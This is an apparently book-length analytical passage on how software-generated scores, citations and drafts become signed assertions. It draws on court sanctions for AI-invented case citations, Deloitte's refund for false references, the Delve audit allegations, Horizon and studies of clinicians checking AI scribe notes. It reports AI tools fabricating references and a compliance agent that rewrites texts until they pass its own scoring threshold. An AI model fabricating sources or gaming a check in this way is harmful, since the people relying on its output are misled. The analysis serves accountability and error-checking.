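Pellworth's president can ask the IT manager where a sentence in the plan came from, but when a draft moves between organisations, the people who finish it may not know that software helped to write it. This happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which a homeowner's trust and its trustee sued an insurer. A retired judge, whom the court had appointed as a "special master" to handle disputes over evidence, described the events in a 2025 order for the Central District of California.

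The plaintiff had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. In April 2025 a partner at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for another trial, used three AI tools to research an outline for a ten-page brief. He emailed the outline to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. An associate there turned it into a draft and checked the cases he had found himself, but assumed someone had already checked those in the outline. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft and assumed the citations would be checked before filing. The draft then went back to Ellis George, which had agreed to file it, and the partner there also assumed someone had checked the citations.

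About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master asked about two authorities he couldn't find. The lawyers sent a revised brief the same day, with an email thanking him for catching the mistakes. The revised brief left out those two errors but had about half a dozen others. The order and the lawyers' sworn statements differ on which firm refiled the brief.

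Under its existing AI policy, K&L Gates blocked legal research tools of this kind for lawyers who had not completed training on the particular tool, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. They received the AI research anyway, in an email from a colleague they trusted. The revised brief carried the electronic signature of the Ellis George partner, the only person who knew that AI had been used.

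Court rules require more of a signatory than the False Claims Act does. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies that its legal arguments are sound to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who sincerely trusts citations that nobody has checked can therefore fall short of that standard, whereas an official who affirms a score without reading it might avoid liability under the False Claims Act if the official sincerely trusted it.

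The special master found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He blamed the Ellis George partner for passing on research without disclosing that it came from AI, and K&L Gates for failing to check it. He thought refiling the defective brief without mentioning AI was perhaps the worst failure. He ordered the two firms to pay $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the other side's costs, and made each firm liable for the full $31,100.

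The special master did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he considered their apologies and admissions sincere. The client had to pay nothing, but he struck out her briefs and refused her request for further access to documents, while acknowledging that she was "clearly not at fault".

### Deloitte Australia's partial refund

Deloitte's dispute with an Australian government department was contractual. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm for about A$440,000 to examine the computer system behind its welfare penalties. Deloitte delivered an independent statement of assurance in June 2025 and a final report in July. In August a journalist told the department that an academic had found references in the report to works that did not exist.

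In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained that the department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, its staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The false references therefore entered the report during a task that looked clerical, after the main analysis.

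Deloitte wrote in the same letter that it had told the department what caused the errors. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) disputed this and said Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations without attributing the errors to generative AI. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, on the grounds that the payment was for a report of professional quality and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department did not need to show that anyone at Deloitte knew the references were false.

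CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. The firm maintained that its corrections did not change its findings. In an October letter (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive apologised and took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with the firm's September letter, which described a review that followed the firm's training and policies but missed some errors.

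The partner in charge of the report was to leave Deloitte, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier. The client recovered some money but had published a defective report. It has since replaced that report twice, most recently in February 2026, according to the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

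The department was still in a better position than the plaintiff in *Lacey*, because it could demand money back from the firm that had made the mistake. The plaintiff had lost a ruling in her lawsuit, and the $31,100 went to her opponent.

New templates from the Australian Department of Finance also change the terms for hiring consultants, who may use only AI systems the client has approved and must check the output and keep detailed records. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the government planned further clauses under which consultants would remain fully responsible for their services whether or not they used generative AI. These terms would make a dispute like Deloitte's easier to settle, since the client would know which tools the consultant had used and would not have to argue about who was responsible for the output.

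### The software supplier

The company that sold Pellworth its compliance product affirms nothing to the government. It could still be liable under the False Claims Act, which also covers anyone who knowingly causes another person to present a false claim or use a false record.

Much would depend on what the supplier knew. If the product skipped the file server because of a bug that nobody had noticed, the supplier did not act knowingly. Suppose instead that several customers had complained that the product marked multi-factor authentication as met after checking only the email system, and the supplier kept the green "compliant" label because it helped sales. The supplier would then be aware of a substantial risk that its customers were posting false scores. If Pellworth's IT manager had entered into the product that the firm had no other servers, the fault would lie mainly with Pellworth.

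Even a supplier that knew of the fault could argue that the president caused the false claim, because she had the duty and the opportunity to check before she affirmed. This argument would be weaker if the supplier had advertised the score as ready to submit, or had told customers that they did not need to check it themselves.

A health care settlement shows that liability can reach a company that supplies information for other people's records. According to Law360's *DOJ Inks $56.5M Deal In Whistleblower Medicare Fraud Suits*, whistleblowers alleged that two companies that carry out health assessments gave private Medicare insurers false diagnoses. The companies and a founder of one of them settled for $56.5 million, so individuals sometimes pay too. The comparison with software is imperfect because those companies allegedly supplied false information about particular patients, while a compliance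 product applies general tests to whatever its customer connects to it.

Technology suppliers can also face claims over their own security. The *Jelly Bean Communications Design LLC settlement* concerned a web design company that allegedly kept inadequate logs of who had viewed applicants' personal information. Its customer shut down the application portal after a data breach, and the company settled without admitting liability. The case concerned the supplier's own alleged failures, so it applies less directly to a supplier whose product miscalculates a customer's score.

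Customers can also be liable for a supplier's shortcomings. MORSECORP admitted that it had used an outside company to host its email for more than four years without making sure that the host met the government's security requirements. MORSECORP still had a duty to check the service it bought.

A software contract may make the customer responsible for checking the output, as the terms for the coding tool Cursor do. Such a clause can decide whether the supplier or the customer bears a loss, but it does not bind the government, which never agreed to it. If Pellworth's contract limited the supplier's liability to one year's fee of $3,500, and Pellworth had to pay the government as much as LOGZONE did, Pellworth could recover less than 1% of the money from the supplier.

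A disclaimer may also be evidence of what each side believed. A supplier that warns customers clearly, next to the score, that the product cannot see unconnected machines can more easily show that it was honest. But if the president has read in that warning that the score may be wrong and that she must check it before affirming, she can hardly claim later that the risk never occurred to her.

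## How a generated score or figure becomes an assertion

The legal question is what Pellworth's president knew when she affirmed the score of 104. The error had entered the record earlier, in steps that nobody at the firm would have called decisions. Because the product had already marked the requirement as met, nobody asked the IT manager whether every remote login needs a second proof of identity. If someone had asked, the old file server might well have come up.

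In most such cases a person still commits the organisation to the figure by saving a form or clicking "Affirm", but nobody considers whether that particular entry is true. This can happen in at least six ways.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where nobody decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled field | Text from a template or an older record | A completed form | The user saves the whole form without judging each entry |
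| Default answer | A question the user skips | The option the designer preselected | The designer chose for customers in general, and nobody chose for this one |
| Missing value treated as a pass | A test that never ran | "Met", or no points lost | The formula has to do something with the blank, and nobody looks at what it does |
| Status label | A number, or a mixture of findings | One word, such as "compliant" | A threshold turns the number into the word |
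| Automatic publication | A draft, or a result from monitoring | A page that customers can read | The page changes without anyone approving the change |
| Reuse without caveats | A figure with its scope and limits | The figure alone | Whoever copies the figure assumes that someone else has checked it |

### Forms that arrive complete

Prefilling a field is often harmless. SPRS fills in the affirming official's details from her registration, and she would gain nothing by retyping them. The risk is greater when a field reports an event or condition that somebody has to observe.

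The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. An anonymous employee of a Delve customer, deepdelver (2026), alleges in *Delve* that many of the product's forms came already filled in, with ten risks for a risk assessment, three incidents for a security simulation and the minutes of a board meeting, and that the customer only had to accept them. Delve's executives have replied that its document templates are only starting points, according to a digest by Observatorio Global UDLAP.

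That reply is reasonable for the list of risks, since many small software companies face the same ones and a company can edit a template to describe its own. It works less well for the minutes, because they are a record of a meeting, and editing can't make them true if the directors never met.

A default answer is harder to spot afterwards. Suppose Pellworth's product asks whether the firm has any other servers, with "No" already selected, and the IT manager pages past it on the way to question 40. The record now contains a "No" that looks the same as a considered answer. The default was sensible because most customers have no other servers, but it became a statement about Pellworth only because nobody changed it.

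People sometimes accept a default knowing that it is wrong. deepdelver writes that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, including one that described staff laptops as centrally managed, because correcting them all would have taken a week. Because somebody decided to accept the errors, if a company in that position were affirming its security to the government, its lawyers could hardly call the result an honest mistake.

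### Blanks that count as passes

A CMMC score starts at 110 and loses points for each unmet requirement, so a program that subtracts only for the failures it has found will give full marks for everything it never tested. Suppose a product tests 60 of the 110 requirements and finds them all met. If it ignores the other 50, it reports 110. If it counts them as unmet, at the average weight of 313/110 points each, it reports about −32. Under the CMMC rule, untested requirements should count as unmet, because a firm needs evidence for each one.

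Missing values can mislead careful people too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited published claims that a compressed language model, a smaller and cheaper version, performs as well as the original. To estimate how often the two versions disagree, a program searched a large collection for comparisons similar to each claim. It matched them partly by bit width, the amount of memory used for each stored number. Two of the claims concerned pruning, which removes parts of a model and has no bit width. The bit width was also blank in 183 of the comparisons, but only because the program lacked labels for their methods. The program treated the blanks as a match and gave the pruned models a disagreement rate measured on a different kind of compression.

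Singh found and disclosed the mismatch. He did not change the matching rule because he had registered it in advance, and he reports that neither result depends on it. A customer of an ordinary compliance product would probably never hear of such a match.

Some software leaves a missing score blank. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system in which a language model scores a text from 0 to 1 against a body of Canadian and Quebec law. If the model's reply is unreadable or states that it has too little information, the system returns no score. The next program still has to handle the missing score properly.

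### A word in place of a number

In the same system, a score threshold determines which texts a human reviewer sees. A text that scores above 0.80 passes, and the process ends. If it scores 0.80 or less, the language model rewrites it and scores it again, up to three times. The system then writes a compliance label and an explanation, and refers the text to a reviewer only if it still fails. The reviewer therefore never sees texts that pass, including those the software rewrote.

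Rewriting a document can make it clearer, but it can't change what the organisation does. For example, a company might disclose in its privacy statement that it keeps customers' records for ever. A new version promising to delete them after two years would probably score better. But if the company published it without changing its practice, the software would have helped the document pass by replacing a true statement with a false one.

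Another weakness is that the label lists three passages of law as sources, although the system retrieves them only after it has finished scoring. For scoring, the language model is given the same general summary of the law for every text. A reader who sees the score beside three legal sources will naturally assume that it came from them.

Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault tested the system on fifteen texts that one person had annotated, and it separated all the conforming texts from the others. Fifteen texts are too few to show how often it would wrongly pass a non-conforming text in ordinary use.

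### Publication and copying

Companies that handle other people's data often publish a "trust page" describing their security to customers. deepdelver alleges that Delve offered a company a fully completed trust page before the company had done any compliance work. The page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, and a simulated recovery of lost data. According to deepdelver, neither had taken place, and the list was unchanged and still untrue after the company finished the process.

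On this account, somebody at the company had to publish the page, so at least one person had a chance to read it first. But if a trust page takes its contents directly from a monitoring product, a faulty test that starts passing overnight can show customers a new statement before anyone at the company has seen it. The company's only decision was to connect the two systems, months earlier.

Copying can make a weak statement look stronger. deepdelver says that when a large buyer sent a company a security questionnaire, Delve's AI tool answered about 70% of it, partly from the policies the company had adopted. Those policies included a template sentence mentioning a 200-hour penetration test. It became company policy when somebody accepted it, and was then given to the buyer as the answer to a direct question. The buyer could not see where it came from. The author adds that the company noticed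 the false answers and kept quiet.

Sometimes a figure is correct but is repeated without its limits. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent? (2026)*, a paper from the compliance company Vanta, scored AI-written programs against checklists based on SOC 2. When the instructions to the AI model included one sentence about SOC 2, the programs met between 86% and 100% of the items. According to the paper, a score of 100% does not mean the program would pass an audit. SOC 2 sets objectives and lets each company and its auditor decide how to meet them, so anyone who calculates a percentage must first make up a checklist. A sales slide would probably show the 100% without that explanation.

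### A claim that exists only as a figure

Singh's audit of compressed models found a claim that, unlike those in a trust page or questionnaire, had no sentence to dispute. He compared six model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, all from one publisher and based on the same kind of evidence. Three included a sentence saying that the compressed model was about as good as the original, two listed the two models' scores side by side, and on the sixth the claim appeared only as a table cell.

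Whether the sixth card asserts anything beyond its figures is debatable. The publisher vouches for the measurement, and a reader of the table will conclude that little was lost in compression. If that conclusion were wrong, the publisher could fairly say it never wrote it. On Brandom's account, a person who asserts something must answer challenges to it, but it is harder to know what to challenge in a table cell than in the sentence "this model is as good as the original".

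Singh's audit of other people's evidence listed 17 claims, with a quotation for each. When he searched the full sources, he could not find one of the quotations. The person or software that recorded it had composed a sentence from a table cell, so for a time the audit credited a publisher with a sentence it had not written. Singh removed that source, leaving 16. Anyone who summarises a table for a colleague can make the same mistake.

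Identical scores can hide different results. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Both versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of all the test questions went from right to wrong after compression and another 17% went from wrong to right, so the total did not change. Similarly, Pellworth and Tarn Valley both scored 88 with entirely different gaps.

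A score also depends on choices made after the test. Singh took one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems and changed only the program that extracts the final answer from the text. The model's measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%.

None of the 16 sources had stated in advance how small a difference had to be to count as negligible, and none had released the question-by-question results needed to check its claim. Singh does not call any of the claims false. The 16 sources can't show how common the practice is, but they do show that a reader may have a precise figure and still be unable to find out what it is supposed to prove.

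### Horizon and the missing option to disagree

Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, was ordinary software with no language model. For years, the Post Office treated figures that Horizon computed as personal debts.

Sub-postmasters ran branches under contract with the Post Office. Horizon used a branch's recorded transactions to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should have. The sub-postmaster counted what was actually there and had to declare the branch's accounts in a trading statement at the end of each trading period, which was usually four or five weeks.

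Suppose Horizon calculated that a branch should hold £21,400 and the sub-postmaster counted £20,000. On the screen, the sub-postmaster could either "make good" the £1,400 shortfall by paying in the money or "settle centrally", which moved the sum to an account with the Post Office. The screen had no option to dispute the figure. Sub-postmasters who thought it was wrong had to telephone a helpline, and they still had to complete the statement before the branch could move into the next trading period.

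The Post Office treated an amount "settled centrally" as a debt and could recover it from the sub-postmaster's pay, although the phrase sounds like a way to postpone the question. So a sub-postmaster who paid at once and one who hoped for an investigation both left a record that showed the money as owed. Neither record included what the sub-postmaster might have wanted to state, that the cash came to £20,000 and the other figure looked wrong.

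According to the Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*, 555 postmasters sued for damages over terminated contracts and prosecutions, and the court first took 23 questions common to their cases. The High Court answered them in March 2019, in Fraser's *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (2019). The Post Office had argued that sub-postmasters were bound by the accounts they declared, but the judge did not accept that a trading statement settled a shortfall the sub-postmaster had disputed through the helpline. He considered what the system had allowed people to say as well as what they had signed.

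The judge was also scathing about how the Post Office looked into disputed figures. In a passage reproduced by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), he considered the case of a Mrs Stubbs, whose member of parliament had reportedly been promised "a full investigation". On the material before the court, the investigation consisted only of Fujitsu, the company behind Horizon, asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". The judge held that this was not an investigation in any normal sense of the word. The Post Office was using the supplier's confidence in its own system as evidence about the cash in one branch.

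In December 2019 a second judgment found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. A trading statement could therefore be wrong even if the sub-postmaster had counted every note correctly, although the finding doesn't prove that every shortfall was false.

Pellworth's president is in one respect better placed than a sub-postmaster was, because SPRS lets her cancel and correct an entry before she affirms it. Her firm simply has no status until she affirms it. A sub-postmaster who refused to declare the accounts could not carry on trading normally, and completing them meant accepting, at least on the screen, that the money was owed.

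### The Delve allegations

Sub-postmasters had reason to doubt the figures they received from Horizon. In the Delve affair, the people whose job was to question the records allegedly received them with the conclusions already written.

In a SOC 2 report, the company describes its systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. An independent accountant then designs tests, examines the evidence and writes a conclusion on each control. A "Type II" report covers how the controls worked over a period, so the accountant needs evidence from the whole period.

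In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their reports was open to the public, and that Delve was writing the reports itself. In March 2026, deepdelver published an analysis of 575 leaked files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II, and 81 were forms for ISO 27001, another security standard.

According to the analysis, 493 of the 494 reports contained the same sentence about scanning devices. Some drafts still had empty, highlighted spaces for the customer's signature, company description and network diagram, but already contained the auditor's tests and final conclusion. A few spreadsheet rows that held only test values, such as "g" or "sdf", had also produced drafts. If the analysis is right, the template could generate an auditor's opinion without any real information about the company.

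Delve has confirmed part of this. In an email to customers, which deepdelver reproduces, its chief executive wrote that human error had made public a document containing links to draft audit reports. He also called the accusations "falsified claims" and assured customers that their reports were still valid. When the analysis appeared, Delve called it "misleading" and said it contained "a number of inaccurate claims", AIChief reported. The chief executive later said that the anonymous posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT.

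Delve's main defence is that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, according to a statement quoted in WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and is plainly hostile to Delve. The defence and the central allegation could both be true, because an independent accountant can sign and issue a report whose conclusions someone else wrote. The important question is whether the accountant tested anything before adopting those conclusions, and neither the leaked drafts nor Delve's statement can settle it.

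Shared wording is weak evidence, since accountants use standard phrases and many small software companies have similar controls. The test results are stronger evidence. According to all 259 Type II drafts, the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had a 99% chance of keeping every customer, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 7%. At 95%, it is about two in a million. The drafts also reported that none of the 259 companies had made a significant change to key staff or their roles.

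deepdelver compared drafts with final reports that customers had published and says the text had not changed, apart from a digital signature in the example shown. If so, the auditors did not correct such statements in those reports before signing. This is one of the more useful claims in the analysis because anyone with both versions could check it, but it comes from one anonymous author who worked for a dissatisfied customer.

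In April 2026, Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company, which one of the founders described as "parting ways", according to The Tech. The same month, the chief executive admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, but did not concede that anyone had written conclusions in advance. The company also said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free new audits, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. By the end of the month, Delve was a defendant in a class action in a federal court in California, according to WeMoral. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations as of early December 2026.

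The accounting profession has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets standards for SOC 2 work and oversees accounting firms' reviews of one another. In May 2026 it alerted reviewers to firms whose SOC 2 engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. It calls such engagements "nonconforming", meaning they fall short of professional standards in important respects.

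The alert warns that one file is often not enough to reveal the problem, and suggests that reviewers who suspect it compare several, often about five. This is sensible because a conclusion copied from a template can look normal on its own. A customer who receives only one SOC 2 report has no others to compare it with.

The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, which gives guidance on professional ethics, describes how an accountant might come to rely on a vendor's draft. It lists contracts in which the software vendor sets the deadline, fixes the audit fee as part of a package or charges the accountant for access to evidence. It also warns against advertising a "100% pass rate". In the same journal's *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility*, a practitioner explains that an accountant can be liable for false claims that a third party, such as a software vendor, makes on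 the accountant's behalf, if the accountant has endorsed them by action or omission.

### When people check only the failures

Delve's critics allege that nobody really tested the controls. More commonly, software runs the tests and people review the ones that failed. This review doesn't correct false passes, where the software marks a requirement as met when it is not, though it feels like an efficient use of time because only failures seem to need fixing.

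The Vanta paper on AI-written code shows a generated score becoming an assertion in a study that set out to measure this. Three of Anthropic's Claude models wrote 24 programs for four tasks, such as storing files or handling logins. For the 16 programs in the main comparison, a simple scorer searched the text for patterns and made 216 judgements about whether a checklist item was present. A separate AI grader read the same programs for meaning. The two disagreed on 27 of the 216 judgements. In 21 of these the scorer was stricter, sometimes absurdly, as when it flagged code for allowing open access that the code was written to refuse.

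People then checked every failure by hand, but checked a pass only if the AI grader had disagreed with it. The scorer had given credit for 157 of the 216 items, and the total after human review was 169. A lower total would have been surprising, because people who look mainly at failures will mainly find points to give back.

The scorer passed one program that had a real defect. The program set up a database so that, outside live use, deleting it would discard the data without a final backup. The scorer looked for an explicit setting to skip the backup, but the program derived that value from another setting. The researchers found the defect only because they had rechecked the passes as well as the failures for the newest of the three models. They did not do this for the 16 earlier programs, so *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* gives no overall rate of false passes.

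A check can also come back clean because it covers too few problems. The researchers first checked the 16 programs for four dangerous practices and found none. After reading the code, they added five more kinds to the checklist and found three serious defects in the same files, including a page that gave out every stored name and email address.

An invented example shows how much this could matter for a CMMC score. A contractor's software marks 95 of the 110 requirements as met and 15 as unmet, but 8% of the 95 are not actually met. Staff thoroughly review the 15 marked unmet and never check the 95.

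- The number of false passes is 95 × 0.08 = 7.6, on average, and all of them survive the review.
- The average requirement is worth 313 ÷ 110 ≈ 2.85 points.
- The score is therefore too high by about 7.6 × 2.85 ≈ 22 points.

The overstatement would be only about 8 points if every false pass were worth one point, and 38 if each were worth five. The 8% is made up, and the result depends heavily on it:

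| Passes that are false | False passes among 95 | Points by which the score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 | 5 |
| 4% | 3.8 | 11 |
| 8% | 7.6 | 22 |
| 15% | 14.3 | 41 |

Suppose the staff fix all 15 failures. The software now shows a perfect 110, but the true score is about 88. That is just enough for conditional status, but the contractor would almost certainly not qualify, because some of the false passes would be worth too many points to defer. If the false passes are spread randomly across the requirements, the chance that all seven or eight are worth a point or less is below 1%.

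The president of this firm would see a perfect score and a file full of evidence that her staff had carefully investigated and repaired every problem the software reported, and both would be genuine. If the staff also checked 15 randomly chosen passes, they would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one that was false, which would give them reason to distrust the rest.

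## How closely people check machine drafts before signing

A signature does not show how much of a draft the signatory read. Researchers can study how closely people check drafts by measuring how much they change before sending, or by identifying the errors in a draft and counting how many remain. Most of the evidence is of the first kind, because software can log changes automatically. It is also the weaker kind, since a person may leave a draft unchanged without reading it or after reading it carefully and finding it correct.

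### Drafts that people send unchanged

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students at a US university to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant. Most had never done this kind of testing. They worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with a set of AI tools. One tool read each conversation, named the type of failure and rated its severity. Another drafted the report, which the student could edit before submitting. Students submitted 160 reports with the drafting tool available, and 150 of them (94%) were unedited.

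The students also tended to keep the other tool's labels, choosing the same category in 264 of the 275 exchanges where it flagged a failure. But in their final judgement, only 51 of 310 attempts had made the assistant fail, far fewer than the tool had flagged. They seem to have thought harder about whether the assistant had failed than about what the report said. One student said that when working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

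This was a classroom exercise in which students had to find as many failures as they could in a limited time, and a bad report would have harmed no one. No one independently checked whether the drafts were accurate, and if all 150 were, leaving them alone was sensible.

Doctors edit more. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried out an AI scribe, a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, in July and August 2024. The vendor could supply editing figures for 960 of the 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors left 143 of the 960 (15%) untouched and changed 9% of the words in the median note. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that range reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors rewrote much more than family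 doctors, but some is probably habit.

Whether 15% is a lot depends on how many drafts needed changing. The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 242 (68%). If they had edited only to correct errors, they would have left about two-thirds of the notes alone. The two samples are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the editing concerned wording, length or layout, so an edited note isn't proof that somebody checked the facts.

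The same caution applies to a much larger collection. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. Clinicians deleted an average of 3.4 sentences per section and added 2.6, so clearly many of them do more than click to sign. But the comparison leaves out sections where the clinician's text was blank, and a count of edits can't show which errors remained.

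### How many errors there are to find

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked at the drafts themselves. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Some were recordings of British doctors with actors, some were American encounters from a research collection, and the researchers wrote 40.

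An AI model searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 findings were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

Some of the errors are alarming. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. One note recorded an electrocardiogram as done that day when the clinic still had to arrange it. Another stated an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. That patient had chest pain and might have needed aspirin.

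The scribes had no patient records, and some of their errors were invented patient names, sexes and dates, which a hospital's own system would often supply. Excluding these errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The headline figure also depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared four standards:

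| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone, told to reject whatever it defensibly could | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model alone, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

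So "I reviewed it and found nothing wrong" can mean very different things. Under the last standard, which resembles an ordinary read before signing, nearly every note had something to fix.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had upheld. One was an author of the paper and confirmed 20 of 21; the other had no part in the study and confirmed 12 of 12. But they also confirmed all 13 of the errors in their samples that the models had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this result whether nearly all the findings are genuine or whether clinicians tend to confirm an error when asked to.

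The study has no human-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's evaluation that found made-up content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes that doctors had written for the same visits, so a signatory who writes everything without software will still make mistakes. More importantly, the study did not measure how many errors clinicians catch before signing, only how many there were to catch.

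Taylor and colleagues reported that 19 of the 356 drafts that the Davis doctors rated (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, a doctor with 20 notes a day would receive about one such draft a day. The doctors were volunteers rating notes of their own visits, and the figure excludes any error they overlooked.

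Voluntary reports also leave out the errors that doctors didn't notice. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses comments that doctors sent from within a scribe app. In that study, 72 comments, or 18.5% of the safety-related feedback, concerned wrong medicine names, doses or instructions.

### When researchers plant the errors

A better test of reviewers is to give them drafts with known errors. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) did this with twenty primary care doctors, who answered simulated patient messages using AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained deliberate errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

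The difference between those two figures shows that in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. A compliance department that treats an edit as evidence of review would have counted those cases as successes.

The experiment was small, with twenty doctors and four errors. The patients were invented, so the doctors had no memory of them that might have made a wrong statement stand out. The result is good evidence that practising doctors can miss errors in a draft, but it doesn't establish a miss rate for other drafts or professions.

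Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied nine eye doctors who used a model's drafts to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The drafts were generally accurate, but these doctors also sometimes accepted the model's suggestions too readily, a tendency called automation bias. They edited some answers directly and told the model what to change in others. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced new errors, so a signatory who asks the model for a correction has to read the draft again.

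### Where review has worked

Human checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some of those errors were probably easy to see, because speech recognition often mishears a word, which can leave a sentence that makes no sense. Modern scribes tend to make mistakes that still make sense to a reader, so these may be harder to spot.

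Doctors also seem able to tell better drafts from worse ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses software to count errors in drafted replies to 1,570 patient messages. Doctors had used only 132 of the drafts. These averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the drafts they discarded. A few omissions, such as failing to refer an urgent problem onwards, were slightly more common in the drafts doctors used. The difference for that error was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages out of 132, so it may be chance.

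*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live trials clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they did use. A doctor who dislikes a draft can write a short reply instead. Pellworth's president does not have that option with a long security plan, because writing another would take weeks.

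### Mass signing before language models

Long before language models, people signed records they had not checked. In many US states, a lender has to go to court to seize a home, and one of its employees swears an affidavit about the debt. Around 2010, lawyers defending homeowners began questioning the people who signed these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the mortgage company GMAC, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, largely without personal knowledge of what they stated. Over 21 working days of eight hours each, that is about one document a minute.

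Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing". Many of the homeowners had fallen behind on their payments, so a large share of the affidavits may have been accurate about the debt, but the signatories often falsely stated that they knew the facts. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

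In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna used software to pick out claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, then passed them to its doctors to reject in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that rejecting 50 claims took about ten seconds.

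Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system checked billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and that the review happened after patients had received treatment. If the software only had to match codes, it may well have been right most of the time. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and nobody can review a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

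### A city manager's ordinances

A 2026 case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether anyone reviewed a draft. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave a reporter his complete ChatGPT history, which covered 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Spell found another county's proposed data centre rules and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later, the city council passed the ordinance 3–0. Before the vote, one council member praised the work without knowing who had written it.

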